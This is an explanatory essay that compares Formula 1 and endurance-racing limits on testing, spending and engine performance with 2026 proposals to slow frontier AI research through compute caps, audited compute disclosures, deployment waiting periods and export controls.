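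The United States had earlier planned to limit total exported computing power more directly. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have given most countries a quota of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, and it formally rescinded most of it in the November 2026 rule.

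### Compute and the gap between models

Nobody has a reliable count of the chips available to Chinese developers, but the rough estimates can be compared using TPP. Analysts put 2024 sales of the H20 at around a million. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China that year, with a median estimate of 140,000. Kessler told Congress in 2025 that Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 that year.

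| Source of chips | Number | Equivalent in H100s, by TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H20 sales, 2024 | About 1 million | 150,000 |
| Smuggling, 2024 (median estimate) | 140,000 | 140,000 if all were as fast as an H100 |
| Huawei production, 2025 (upper estimate) | 200,000 | 160,000 if all were its 910C |
| One company's H200 allowance, 2026 | Up to 100,000 | 100,000 |

On these figures, smuggling may have brought in about as much training performance in 2024 as all the legal H20s, or only a tenth as much. For comparison, the research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft alone bought 485,000 of Nvidia's H100-generation chips that year.

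Epoch AI's 2025 survey of large AI computing clusters found that about 75% of their performance was in the United States and 15% in China. The survey covered only a fraction of the world's clusters and sorted them by location, so China's share excludes computing that Chinese companies rented abroad. Epoch AI also estimated that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025, and that the gap ranged from four to 14 months. In late 2026, the best Chinese models were still only months behind.

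The two estimates fit together well. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and efficiency threefold, the leaders' effective compute grows about 12-fold a year. A developer with equally good methods and a fifth of the compute would be just under eight months behind, or six months behind if efficiency grew sixfold. This match does not prove the controls caused the gap. Chinese developers also trailed before 2022, when they could buy any chip, and since then they have been able to shorten the gap by distilling American models.

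The same arithmetic suggests that tighter limits that halved the Chinese share, making the ratio ten to one, would add only about three months to the gap. Those three months may matter a good deal if the purpose is to keep the United States ahead. If the purpose is to keep a particular dangerous capability out of China's reach, the controls delay it by less than a year, even with tighter limits.

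## Limits on research resources: wind tunnels, computing and budgets

Formula 1 limits research directly, whereas export controls do so only indirectly, by limiting the chips a developer can buy. Formula 1 teams test new bodywork using scale models in wind tunnels and computer simulations of airflow, a method called computational fluid dynamics (CFD). In the 2000s the richest teams ran their tunnels day and night and bought supercomputers. The teams agreed on limits among themselves in 2009, and the FIA later wrote similar ones into its regulations as the aerodynamic testing restrictions.

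The limits on computer simulation are the closest of racing's input limits to a rule on AI compute. Simulations help engineers find a faster design, much as experiments help an AI developer find a better algorithm.

### Trading wind for computing

In the mid-2010s, one formula covered both kinds of testing:

wind time ≤ wind limit × (1 − CFD use/CFD limit)

In 2015 teams could run a wind tunnel fan for up to 25 hours a week. The limit on computational fluid dynamics (CFD) was 25 teraflops (trillions of operations a second), averaged over a testing period of several weeks. The more CFD a team used, the less wind tunnel time it was allowed. A team that used 10 teraflops could run the fan for 15 hours a week, and a team that used all 25 could not run it at all.

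Each teraflop a team used meant one hour less in the wind tunnel, so teams wanted as much real simulation as possible from each one. The counting method gave them a way to get it, because it used their processors' theoretical peak speed. This is the number of cores (the separate processors on a chip) times the clock speed times the most operations a core can perform in each clock cycle. CFD software rarely comes near this peak because it spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

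Suppose one step of a simulation takes 100 milliseconds, five for arithmetic and 95 for waiting on memory. If a chipmaker cuts the chip's arithmetic speed to a quarter, the arithmetic takes 20 milliseconds and the whole step takes 115. The chip's rated speed has fallen by 75%, but its actual speed on this simulation has fallen by only 13%. If the limit counts rated speed multiplied by running time, a team can now run about 3.5 times as many simulations within it.

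AMD reportedly made Formula 1 teams a server chip based on this principle, nicknamed Fangio after the 1950s champion. Nvidia's H20 later made the same trade-off under US export rules.

### Counting processor time

The FIA has since separated the two allowances and changed the unit. The operational regulations now in force, the FIA's *2026 Formula 1* (2026), count simulation in allocation-unit hours:

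allocation-unit hours = cores × seconds × clock speed in GHz / 3,600

One core running at 1 GHz for an hour uses one unit. The formula does not count how many operations the core can perform in each cycle, so a team gains nothing by choosing a core that performs fewer.

The year has six testing periods of about eight to ten weeks each. Each team's limits depend on its championship position, rising in steps of five percentage points from 70% of the base for first place to 115% for tenth place or lower. Last year's final standings apply to the first three periods, and this year's standings after the third period apply to the last three.

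| Limit per period | Base (100%) | First place (70%) | Tenth or lower, or new (115%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind-tunnel runs | 320 | 224 | 368 |
| Hours with the wind on | 80 | 56 | 92 |
| Hours occupying the tunnel | 400 | 280 | 460 |
| New shapes simulated | 2,000 | 1,400 | 2,300 |
| Allocation-unit hours | 6 million | 4.2 million | 6.9 million |

McLaren won the 2025 teams' championship, so it began 2026 with 4.2 million units per period. At 2.5 GHz, that is 1.68 million core-hours, enough to run 1,250 cores continuously for eight weeks. Seven large modern servers hold that many cores. If McLaren also used all 1,400 of its new shapes, it would have an average of 3,000 units, or 1,200 core-hours, for each.

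With only a limit on computing, a team that made its software twice as fast could try more shapes. The limit on shapes prevents this, although the team can still simulate each shape in more detail. AI compute rules have no equivalent limit, because nobody has found a natural way to count the ideas that a lab tests.

Counting shapes gives teams a reason to test several ideas in one shape. A car with a different front wing design on each side would test two designs but count as one shape, so the rules require symmetrical bodywork, with a few exceptions. Two cars in the same simulation count as two shapes. Engineers also may not use the conditions at the edge of a simulation to imitate a part that isn't in the model.

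### Clauses against cheaper counting

The new unit gave teams a reason to run their chips more slowly. In the example above, halving the clock speed would halve the rate at which the chip uses up the allowance. A step would still take only 105 milliseconds, because the memory would run as fast as before, so the team would use about half as many units for the same work. The FIA therefore forbids teams to declare a clock speed below the manufacturer's standard figure. If they run the chip faster than standard, they must count the highest speed it could reach.

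Teams may still choose a chip that does more in each cycle. AMD announced in 2022 that its processors had improved Mercedes's CFD performance by 20% during the previous season. AMD sold the chips and sponsored the team, so the figure is partly an advertisement. But if all of that gain came from more work per unit of allowance, a champion's 70% allowance would be equivalent to 84%, almost as much as the fourth-placed team's 85%. Any type of computer a team declares must be available to all its rivals, so a team cannot use a private chip, but it can still be the first to find the best public one.

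Teams can also develop better CFD techniques without using up the allowance. Simulations for this purpose fall outside the limits if they use a shape that the team first simulated more than 30 months ago or one that the FIA supplies to everybody. The FIA has therefore capped the amount of computing used on new cars and left most research into efficiency unrestricted. The regulations provide for periodic revisions of the limits as simulation improves.

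The treatment of machine learning is less settled. The regulations class any use of it on simulation results as part of a restricted simulation, so a team cannot have an affiliate do that work and pass on the results freely. But the compute limit covers only the solver, the program that calculates the airflow. On a plain reading, a team could train a model on thousands of past simulations, use it to predict which new shapes are promising, and send only those to the solver. Neither the training nor the rejected shapes would count against the main limits. If the predictions are good, each of the 1,400 shapes becomes more useful.

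The solver must currently run on ordinary processors (CPUs). The FIA plans to allow graphics processors (GPUs), the kind of chip used for AI, from 2028, and will need another way to count them. An Nvidia H100 has 132 processor blocks, each containing 128 small arithmetic units that Nvidia calls cores. If the present formula counted blocks rather than cores, an hour on the chip would use 1/128 as much of a team's allowance. That difference would be far larger than the one between the allowances of the first- and last-placed teams.

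Other clauses deal with outside help. The American team Haas was not subject to the testing limits before its first season in 2016. It bought many parts from Ferrari and used Ferrari's wind tunnel. Rivals suspected that Ferrari was learning from Haas's tests, though nobody established that Ferrari had broken a rule. In November 2015 Mercedes asked the stewards to clarify what was allowed, and the FIA tightened the rules for the following year.

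The current limits also cover work by a team's associates and contractors, and by outsiders who do the work for their own purposes and later pass the results to the team. All restricted wind-tunnel work for a team must take place in the one tunnel it has nominated. A team that exceeds a limit loses at least ten times the excess from its next allowance, so five extra wind-tunnel runs would reduce that allowance by at least 50 runs.

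### The cost cap

A team with limited testing can still hire more aerodynamicists to choose what to test. Money buys nearly every input, so a spending limit covers many substitutes that rule-makers could not list individually. Formula 1 introduced its cost cap in 2021, at $145 million a year. The cap excluded marketing, the pay of drivers and the three best-paid staff, and several other costs. Before adjustments for inflation and extra races, it was lower in the next few years. It rose to $215 million in 2026, partly because it now covers more kinds of spending.

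Red Bull broke the cap in the cap's first year. The team had reported spending about £3.7 million less than the limit, but the FIA found that it had wrongly left out or adjusted £5.6 million of costs, including catering and some employment costs. Correcting these errors put the team £1.86 million, or 1.6%, over the limit. The FIA accepted that the excess would have been about £430,000, or 0.4%, if a tax credit had been treated correctly. Red Bull maintained that the mistakes had not improved its performance.

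In October 2022 the team agreed to a fine of $7 million and a 10% cut in its aerodynamic testing for a year. The fine did not count towards the cap, so it did not reduce what the team could spend on the car. The cut lowered a champion's testing allowance from 70% of the base to 63%. The team's head, Christian Horner, predicted that the reduction in testing would slow the car by between a quarter and half a second a lap.

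Red Bull then won 21 of the 22 races in 2023. The team had designed most of that car before the penalty began, so the wins do not prove that the penalty was harmless. Its engineers spent much of 2023 on the next car, and Red Bull finished third in 2024. But McLaren and Ferrari had also improved a lot, and there is no way to tell how much of Red Bull's decline came from lost testing.

The harder disputes concern sister companies. When the cap arrived, several large teams moved engineers into technology businesses that work on road cars, racing yachts and other projects outside Formula 1. These businesses could serve the reasonable aim of keeping skilled people employed, but they could also develop a tool or method on somebody else's budget and bring it back to the racing team. At the start of 2023, an FIA technical directive set out how teams must account for such transfers. Ideas are harder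 to audit than payments between companies, because an engineer can carry an idea from one job to the next without creating an invoice.

### Whether the teams got closer

The cars did become closer in speed. In 2019 the slowest team, Williams, was often two seconds or more slower than the best time in the first part of qualifying. By 2024 and 2025, the gap between the fastest and slowest cars was little more than a second at many circuits. Four teams won races in 2024, and McLaren beat Ferrari to the constructors' championship by only 14 points.

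Close lap times did not prevent one team from dominating, because a car that is consistently a few tenths of a second faster can win most races. Red Bull's record season came in the cap's third year, and McLaren won the 2025 teams' title with six races left. Both teams had the smallest testing allowance in the field.

It is also hard to say how much of the closer racing came from the limits, because other changes came at around the same time. The cost cap and the sliding scale for testing both began in 2021, along with a more equal division of prize money. New design rules followed in 2022 and then stayed fairly stable, which usually lets slower teams catch up by copying. The limits probably helped, since they stopped the leaders from using bigger budgets to pull far ahead.

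These limits were meant to restrain costs and bring the teams closer in performance. They did not make the cars slow, and every team kept improving its car within its allowance.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research in case a slowdown becomes necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate one.

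The blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reported that the letter had 1,224 signatures and that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The signatories said that competition deters any company or country from slowing down alone, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described their position as a prisoner's dilemma. Racing teams faced much the same problem with wind tunnels. A team that cut its testing alone would have lost, but all the teams could save money by cutting together.

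Some critics, including Nate Soares of MIRI, thought the letter too mild. Soares objected that it presented AI as a benefit that needed some extra care, when he considers it a threat to human survival. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* identified three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that preparing to slow it down is a good response. Experience from motor racing is relevant only to the third claim, and mostly to whether a slowdown can be enforced.

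### Shares for customers, safety and research

The most detailed proposals since the letter come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested that a company use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That would leave no more than 5% for making models more capable.

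The publication rules are meant to save auditors from having to decide which research is really about safety. If a company used its safety share to improve its products, it would bear the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. But a company might keep its best code out of safety work to avoid revealing it, which would make the work less useful. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start the safety minimum at about 5%, adjust the publication rules until they worked, and only then raise the minimum.

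By November the project had turned to a direct limit. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of compute that a company spends on capabilities research, which includes experiments, data generation, training and the AI agents that help with these. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the period when AI systems would rapidly improve their successors, by one year. They say they are not very confident in any one detail. They also expect a year to be too short to make advanced AI safe, and want governments to use the time to arrange something more durable.

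Their example shows how a company might divide its compute before and after such a change, with about 20% for capabilities. The figures are illustrative and do not describe a real company.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
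| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

A company could keep all its chips running and sell most of the computing it took away from research, so this kind of limit would cost it less than a ban on large training runs.

### What a 15% cap would do

Going from 66% to 15% would cut a company's research compute by 77%. The effect on progress depends on how well other inputs can replace it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour stayed the same, the cut would reduce progress to 51% of its former rate.

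But labour would not stay the same, because AI agents that do research also run on the capped compute. If they did all the work, and their number also fell by 77%, progress would drop to 23%. The cap therefore becomes more effective as AI does more of the research. METR found that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Tadepalli notes that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Allowing for that extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's own share of the acceleration below half, and concludes that this favours limits on research compute.

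The cap loosens over time because it is a share of a growing total. If a company's total compute doubles every year, 15% of it will equal 66% of the starting total after 2.1 years. If the total triples every year, this takes 1.3 years. Formula 1's base of 6 million units is a fixed amount, so a team that buys more computers gets no more simulation. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a rule closer to Formula 1's, with a hard cap on total research compute, a progressive tax below the cap and a limit on single training runs as a backstop.

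A fixed amount restrains research for longer but leaves more unused chips to switch to research if the limit ends. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises this objection to a separate proposal for an international deal lasting many years. It cites the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times the compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By that estimate, a company that suddenly returned from 15% to 66% would progress about 2.8 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge the problem but consider it less serious for American rules, which they expect to last only a year or so before China catches up.

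They also acknowledge that their constant-share approach gains most of its extra time early, while models are still relatively weak. They would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and AI systems could help more with safety research. In August they preferred, in principle, to limit each company's estimated risk, though they thought such a system would take longer to build and be easier to corrupt.

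### Checking how a company uses its compute

An audited report, which the AI Futures Project calls a verified compute allocation disclosure, would have to come first. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI needs one, including plans that don't limit compute. For example, if a rule forbids a company to use its newest model for research, an auditor has to know that no hidden computers are running the model. The auditor therefore has to establish both that the company has described its known computing correctly and that it has no other computing.

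Under the proposal, a company would log every job on its chips, convert different types of chip to a common unit, and sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that do not. Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), the fuller version on the proposal's website, suggests publishing the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 projects outside the capabilities category. Auditors would pick these projects at random, with larger ones more likely to be chosen.

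A sample of 30 projects would catch large misstatements more reliably than small ones. If 10% of the compute in the other categories really belonged to capabilities research, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project. If the true figure were 2%, the chance would be 45%. Somebody would also have to recognise the project as capabilities research from its description.

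Dean and Larsen say their basic method would not withstand the pressure of a binding cap. They worry most about research that a company puts in the wrong category and computing that takes place outside its accounts. Both can happen without a deliberate lie, since staff who want to stay under a limit can convince themselves that a doubtful project belongs elsewhere. Dean and Larsen think that, with additional safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to mislead them.

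How good that is depends on whether the 6% is a share of all compute or of the reported figure. If it is a share of all compute, a company reporting 15% for capabilities might be using 21%, two fifths more than the cap allows. By the formula Tadepalli uses, this would speed up software progress by 16% to 40%, depending on how much of the labour was AI. If it is a share of the reported figure, the company would be using less than 16%. Either way, the 6% is an estimate for a system nobody has yet run, whereas Formula 1's auditors found a 1.6% overspend in their first year.

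The FIA's task is in some ways simpler than separating AI capabilities research from safety research. The FIA must decide whether a simulation shows how gas flows around a Formula 1 car, whatever the simulation's stated purpose. "Capabilities" has no such physical definition, and a method for checking a model's answers can make the model safer and also help to train a stronger one.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, take much the same approach as the FIA. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. They note that counting everything an AI company does would be the simplest definition but would leave no allowance for safety research or for serving customers. If their narrower exceptions prove too hard to judge, they suggest removing those for safety work and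 product development.

Dean and Larsen raise the problem of computing that falls outside a company's accounts, which resembles the disputes over Haas and the sister companies. The FIA deals with about a dozen teams, each with one nominated tunnel and a declared set of computers, but an AI company may own some data centres, rent space in others and buy services from competitors. Their proposal would begin with disclosures under California's SB 53 and move to company accounts or another channel with real penalties for false statements. They hope that executives who are liable for the figures will check them carefully.

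### Other ways to slow the research

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, supports preparing for a slowdown but says that input limits "seem fairly easy to game". He would combine them, in sequence, with safety standards that a company must meet before going further and with limits on how fast models may improve. The AI Futures Project replies that the alternatives also need verified accounts of compute, because a company could break any of those rules on unmonitored computers.

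Others want to restrict what companies do with new models. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, would rather block their use inside the company than move compute. On 30 November, Dario Amodei proposed a version of this in which a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one. As an experiment, he committed Anthropic to a 14-day wait.

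In reply, Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and one of 14 days by about two weeks. Anthropic had also delayed a large training run by six weeks, which Lifland expects to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more. Anthropic's other research continued during the pause, so the next run could use whatever it had found.

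These figures make a 15% cap look several times stronger than the longest of those waiting periods. But the same group proposed the cap and built the model behind the estimates, and it describes the uncertainty as wide. Despite the gap in the estimates, elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rated caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. A cap works at once, while a waiting period has more effect later, and they would ideally use both.

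Compute for safety research can also come from customers' share instead of from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economist's model to compare the two sources. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, early safety research using customers' compute reduces it to 51%. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research reduced it by no more than one further percentage point. On this view, the AI Futures Project would be wrong to give customers more of the compute.

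But Gan's result depends on assumptions that favour it. The model limits how long a regulator may delay any capability, so it cannot be used to estimate what a long delay would achieve. It also assumes that extra safety compute produces useful safety knowledge. Larsen and Dean doubt that any amount of compute could solve the safety problem in a year or two, which is partly why they want to slow capabilities research.

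The most common political objection is that if America slowed down, China would overtake it. Lifland and colleagues estimate that Chinese developers are four to eight months behind. They think catching up would take about a year if American companies stopped, partly because Chinese developers would have no newer American models to copy. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the more important lead is in computing power, which he puts at nine to one.

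If Chinese developers kept two thirds of their compute for capabilities research and American developers cut that share to 15%, the American advantage in research compute would shrink from nine to one to about two to one. But several competing companies share the American total. If three companies split it equally and China pooled its compute in one project, each American company would have about two thirds as much compute for capabilities research as the Chinese project.

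## Limits adjusted to measured performance

A fixed limit lets competitors get as much performance as they can from the permitted amount. Rule-makers can instead measure performance and keep adjusting the limit until it reaches the level they want. Endurance racing has done this for years, and Formula 1 introduced a milder version for its engines in 2026.

Adjusting limits to measured performance removes the problem of rising efficiency. If engineers get more from each unit of the input, the next adjustment cuts the amount allowed and performance returns to the target. The rule-maker does not need to predict the gain or know where it came from, because lap times reflect it whether the source is a better piston, a hidden diffuser or a wing that bends at speed.

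But competitors can choose how hard they try while officials are measuring them. A team that hides 1% of its speed will seem 1% less efficient, and the next adjustment will give it about 1% too much. In racing, hiding speed this way is called sandbagging. Economists call the underlying problem the ratchet effect. Soviet planners tended to raise the next target for any factory that beat its current one, so managers learned not to beat it by much.

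### Balance of performance in endurance racing

The World Endurance Championship is a series of long sports-car races that includes the Le Mans 24 Hours. In its top class, Hypercar, a manufacturer can either design the whole car itself or start from a chassis by one of four approved builders and use a standard hybrid system. Under a system called balance of performance, the FIA and the Automobile Club de l'Ouest (ACO), which organises Le Mans, adjust the limits on each car model so that different designs run at similar speed.

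*Moving target* (Kilbey, 2026) describes the current method, which starts in a wind tunnel. Before the 2026 season, every car went to the same tunnel for homologation. Officials consider each car's drag, downforce, centre of gravity, fuel consumption and type of drivetrain, which the rules keep within narrow ranges. They then set each car's weight and power so that all cars have the same potential at a particular circuit.

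Next they correct these figures using track results. They take a percentage of each car's best laps from recent representative races, leave out laps on which the driver was saving fuel or tyres, and adjust weight and power again. They repeat this for each of the season's eight events but change nothing during a race weekend, according to *WEC to stop publishing BoP figures in 2026* (2026).

Officials have no race results for setting a new car's limits. When Genesis joined in 2026, they balanced its car to match the best in the field, to guard against surprises. A manufacturer therefore cannot get a generous allowance just because nobody has measured its car's performance.

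Officials mainly adjust weight and power, but they also set how much energy a car may use. The FIA's *Balance of Performance for Hypercar category* (2025) also covers refuelling and the speed at which a hybrid car may start driving its front wheels. The changes are usually small. *Balance of Performance revealed for Le Mans 24 Hours* (2025) reports that Toyota was allowed 12 kilowatts (2.4%) more power for the 2025 race than the year before, and Ferrari 4 kilowatts (0.8%) more.

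The system has kept speeds steady. From 2021, when the Hypercar class began, to 2025, the pole lap at Le Mans stayed between 3 minutes 23.0 seconds and 3 minutes 24.6 seconds, a range of less than 1%. In 2017, a car from the much more expensive class that Hypercar replaced had lapped in 3 minutes 14.8 seconds. Restrictions on development are part of the reason speeds have stayed steady. Manufacturers need permission to upgrade a Hypercar, and the authorities are supposed to grant it only when the car has a clear deficit.

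Making the racing fair is harder. A 1% error in a car's speed changes its lap time at Le Mans by about two seconds, which adds up to more than 11 minutes over the race. In 2024, Ferrari beat Toyota by 14 seconds. Safety-car periods had bunched the field, but an error too small to detect could still have decided the result.

### Sandbagging and the 2023 Le Mans dispute

For 2023, the authorities and manufacturers agreed on a system meant to make sandbagging pointless. Officials would balance the cars by simulating what each could do, without using race lap times. They could make only limited changes before the end of Le Mans, so a team would gain nothing by driving slowly in the early races.

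Toyota won the first three races of the 2023 World Endurance Championship season. Less than two weeks before Le Mans, the FIA and the ACO added 37 kilograms to the Toyota, 24 to the Ferrari, 11 to the Cadillac and three to the Porsche. According to Motor Sport Magazine's *Sandbagging is back as WEC tries to force a level Le Mans* (2023), the guidelines required the manufacturers' unanimous agreement for changes this broad, but the authorities never asked for it. The FIA and the ACO called the change a correction and said the differences between cars had been greater than expected. Ferrari won the race, 81 seconds ahead of Toyota.

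If officials would add weight to a fast car despite the agreement, teams again had reason to hide their speed. The magazine predicted that nobody would show their full pace at the official test a few days later, although the manufacturers had reportedly heard that nothing would change between the test and the race. Nobody proved that any particular team held back, which is typical of such disputes because a driver who is hiding a car's speed looks much like one who is saving fuel.

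The dispute also exposed a weakness in simulation. Toyota was in its third season with its car and knew how to get the most from it, while several rivals were racing new designs, so the racing was unequal even though the cars had equal potential. Wind tunnel results are hard to fake, but they don't measure a team's experience. The 2026 method uses them together with lap times, which reflect how well a team uses its car but which a driver can fake.

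The authorities now have several defences against sandbagging. In April 2026 they refused to say how they would balance the cars for Le Mans, so that teams would not know how to behave in the two races before it. They also dropped a plan to handicap successful cars, because teams might have held back to avoid the handicap. The Race's *WEC's bold 2026 plan could actually work* raises the possibility of using results from more races, so that a sandbagging team would have to sacrifice more races.

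Organisers can punish teams for hiding their cars' speed, but rarely do. IMSA, which runs the main American sports-car series, penalised Lamborghini and its customer teams after the 2016 Daytona 24 Hours because their cars were faster in the race than expected from their earlier running.

Since 2023, the World Endurance Championship has also tried to limit lobbying by restricting what competitors may say in public about balance of performance. The Race's *The consequences of IMSA adopting WEC's 'gag order' policy* reports that IMSA followed in 2026. The first penalty was a suspended €10,000 fine for Toyota in 2024 over comments by its race director, according to Autosport. Teams cannot appeal the championship committee's decisions.

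In 2026 the authorities also stopped publishing each car's figures. They argued that the public would misinterpret the figures without the homologation data, which they never publish. Outsiders now find it much harder to judge the system, which has had problems. In 2025 the ACO's president, Pierre Fillon, said that the process "clearly did not work this year", as Only Endurance reported. He said there had been "too many gaps between races", but that balance of performance itself was not at fault.

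### Formula 1's engine concessions

When Formula 1 last introduced a new kind of engine, in 2014, Mercedes built the best one and won eight teams' championships in a row. Homologation and spending limits make it hard for a manufacturer that starts behind to catch up, so for 2026 the FIA created additional development and upgrade opportunities (ADUO). Manufacturers that are behind may change parts of a homologated engine, spend more under their cost cap, and use test benches for more hours. The FIA does not slow the best engine or give anyone extra fuel, and its *Power Ups* (2026) says that ADUO "is not a kind of balance of performance".

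The FIA's index measures only the combustion engine. It uses the torque and speed of the shaft that carries power to the gearbox, the electric motor's power, and a weighting for the effect of power on lap time. Multiplying torque by speed gives the total power, and subtracting the electric motor's power leaves the combustion engine's.

Subtracting the motor's power from the total to estimate the combustion engine's power magnifies errors. If the engine and motor together produce 750 kilowatts and the motor accounts for 350 of them, a 1% error in the total changes the combustion figure by 7.5 kilowatts, or nearly 2%. Averaging over many laps reduces random errors but not a consistent bias in a sensor. The FIA also doesn't correct for fluid temperatures or the car's aerodynamics, so an engine may look weaker if the team runs it hot to save space on radiators.

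A difference of 2% matters a great deal, because it is also the width of each band in the rules.

| Deficit to the best combustion engine | Extra upgrades, this season and next | Extra spending allowed per review |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | None | None |
| 2% to 4% | 1 and 1 | $3 million |
| 4% to 6% | 2 and 2 | $4.65 million |
| 6% to 8% | 2 and 2 | $6.35 million |
| 8% to 10% | 2 and 2 | $8 million |
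| 10% or more | 2 and 2 | $11 million, plus up to $8 million brought forward in 2026 only |

In the rules published on 28 April, after the season had started, the FIA still noted that it would confirm or adjust the 2% figure once work on the measurements was complete.

Three reviews took place in 2026. The first covered the opening five races and ranked Red Bull's engine as the best. This was a surprise, because Red Bull had never built a Formula 1 engine and Mercedes had won every race so far. The FIA put Mercedes between 2% and 4% behind, and Ferrari, Audi and Honda at least 4% behind. Mercedes could therefore make one upgrade in 2026 and one in 2027, and the other three manufacturers could make two in each year. All five races came before the hot test that followed the compression-ratio dispute, so the ranking included whatever Mercedes gained from its disputed design.

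Red Bull asked the FIA to check the results. Its team principal, Laurent Mekies, said there was "not a single data point" to suggest that Red Bull was leading, according to *Blow for Red Bull as FIA reveals results of second F1 ADUO* (2026). The FIA stood by its analysis and in August called it "incredibly robust".

Both sides may have been right about different things. The index does not count the electric motor, which supplies almost half of the maximum power, or how well a team recovers and uses electrical energy over a lap. It also leaves out the rest of the car. Mercedes could have had the best complete power unit and the best car with only the second-best combustion engine.

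The concessions cover more parts than the measurement does. A manufacturer that qualifies because its combustion engine is weak may also upgrade its electric motor, battery system and control electronics. Mercedes could use concessions meant for a lagging combustion engine to improve a part that was probably already ahead.

The later reviews changed little. IANS's *No F1 manufacturer to get extra upgrade tokens as FIA shares final* (2026) reported on 10 November that, after the third review, the FIA said the gaps had "evolved" but no manufacturer had earned further upgrades. The FIA publishes only the number of upgrades, so the exact gaps are unclear. After the second review, The Race's *What F1's new engine verdict has* (2026) pointed out that Mercedes could have been anywhere from almost 2% ahead of Red Bull to almost 4% behind.

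### Why nobody wanted the best engine

A manufacturer earns upgrades only once a season, but it gets the extra spending allowance and test time after every review. If Mercedes stayed between 2% and 4% behind, it could spend an extra $9 million over the year, about 7% of the $130 million annual cap on engine spending, while Red Bull would get nothing.

The FIA's single-seater director, Nikolas Tombazis, doubted that any manufacturer would underperform on purpose. In an interview for *Tombazis open to ADUO changes for 2027* (2026), he argued that extra opportunities are pointless to a manufacturer that never uses them to get to the top. That is a good argument against underperforming permanently, but a manufacturer could still underperform at first to gain the extra opportunities and then use them to get ahead.

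The better argument is that the FIA measures engines in races that count for the championship. Giving up 2% of combustion power would mean losing about 8 kilowatts, or 11 horsepower, which is worth at least 0.2 seconds a lap by the estimates in the compression-ratio dispute. Few teams could accept that loss for five races in return for one upgrade. A team with a large advantage elsewhere might, but nobody has shown that Mercedes or any other manufacturer did so. The incentive is strongest near the edge of a band. An engine that is 3.9% behind needs to lose only another 0.1% to earn a second upgrade in each year.

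Tombazis conceded that the system had "some weaknesses" and should ideally cover the whole power unit. Treze (2026) reports in *FIA warning resurfaces after Red Bull's shock benchmark engine verdict* that the FIA had wanted a more detailed measurement from the start, including turbocharger characteristics and air temperatures, but the manufacturers chose a simpler one. As described, the FIA's proposal would have measured combustion more accurately but still left out the electrical side, so it might not have changed the ranking.

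By mid-November the FIA had not announced any change for 2027. Hunt (2026), in *Flawed Formula*, quotes Tombazis as saying the FIA was exploring "refinements to the methodology" with manufacturers and teams. The main options are to refine the combustion measurement or to measure the whole power unit. Some people have suggested using championship positions instead, as the limits on aerodynamic testing do. That would have denied Mercedes any concessions in 2026, but it would also help a manufacturer with an excellent engine in a poor car.

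Changing the rules requires support from most of the manufacturers, and Red Bull's rivals benefit from the present system. The FIA can act alone if the upgrades create a competitive imbalance, but the rules do not define "competitive imbalance".

### Capability thresholds in AI

The closest equivalent in AI is a capability threshold, which requires extra precautions when a model can do something dangerous, however much computation went into it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all set such thresholds for when a model needs stronger security and tighter controls on its use.

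In May 2025, for example, Anthropic applied stricter protections to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, though it had not established that the model could. As with Genesis, uncertainty led to the stricter limit.

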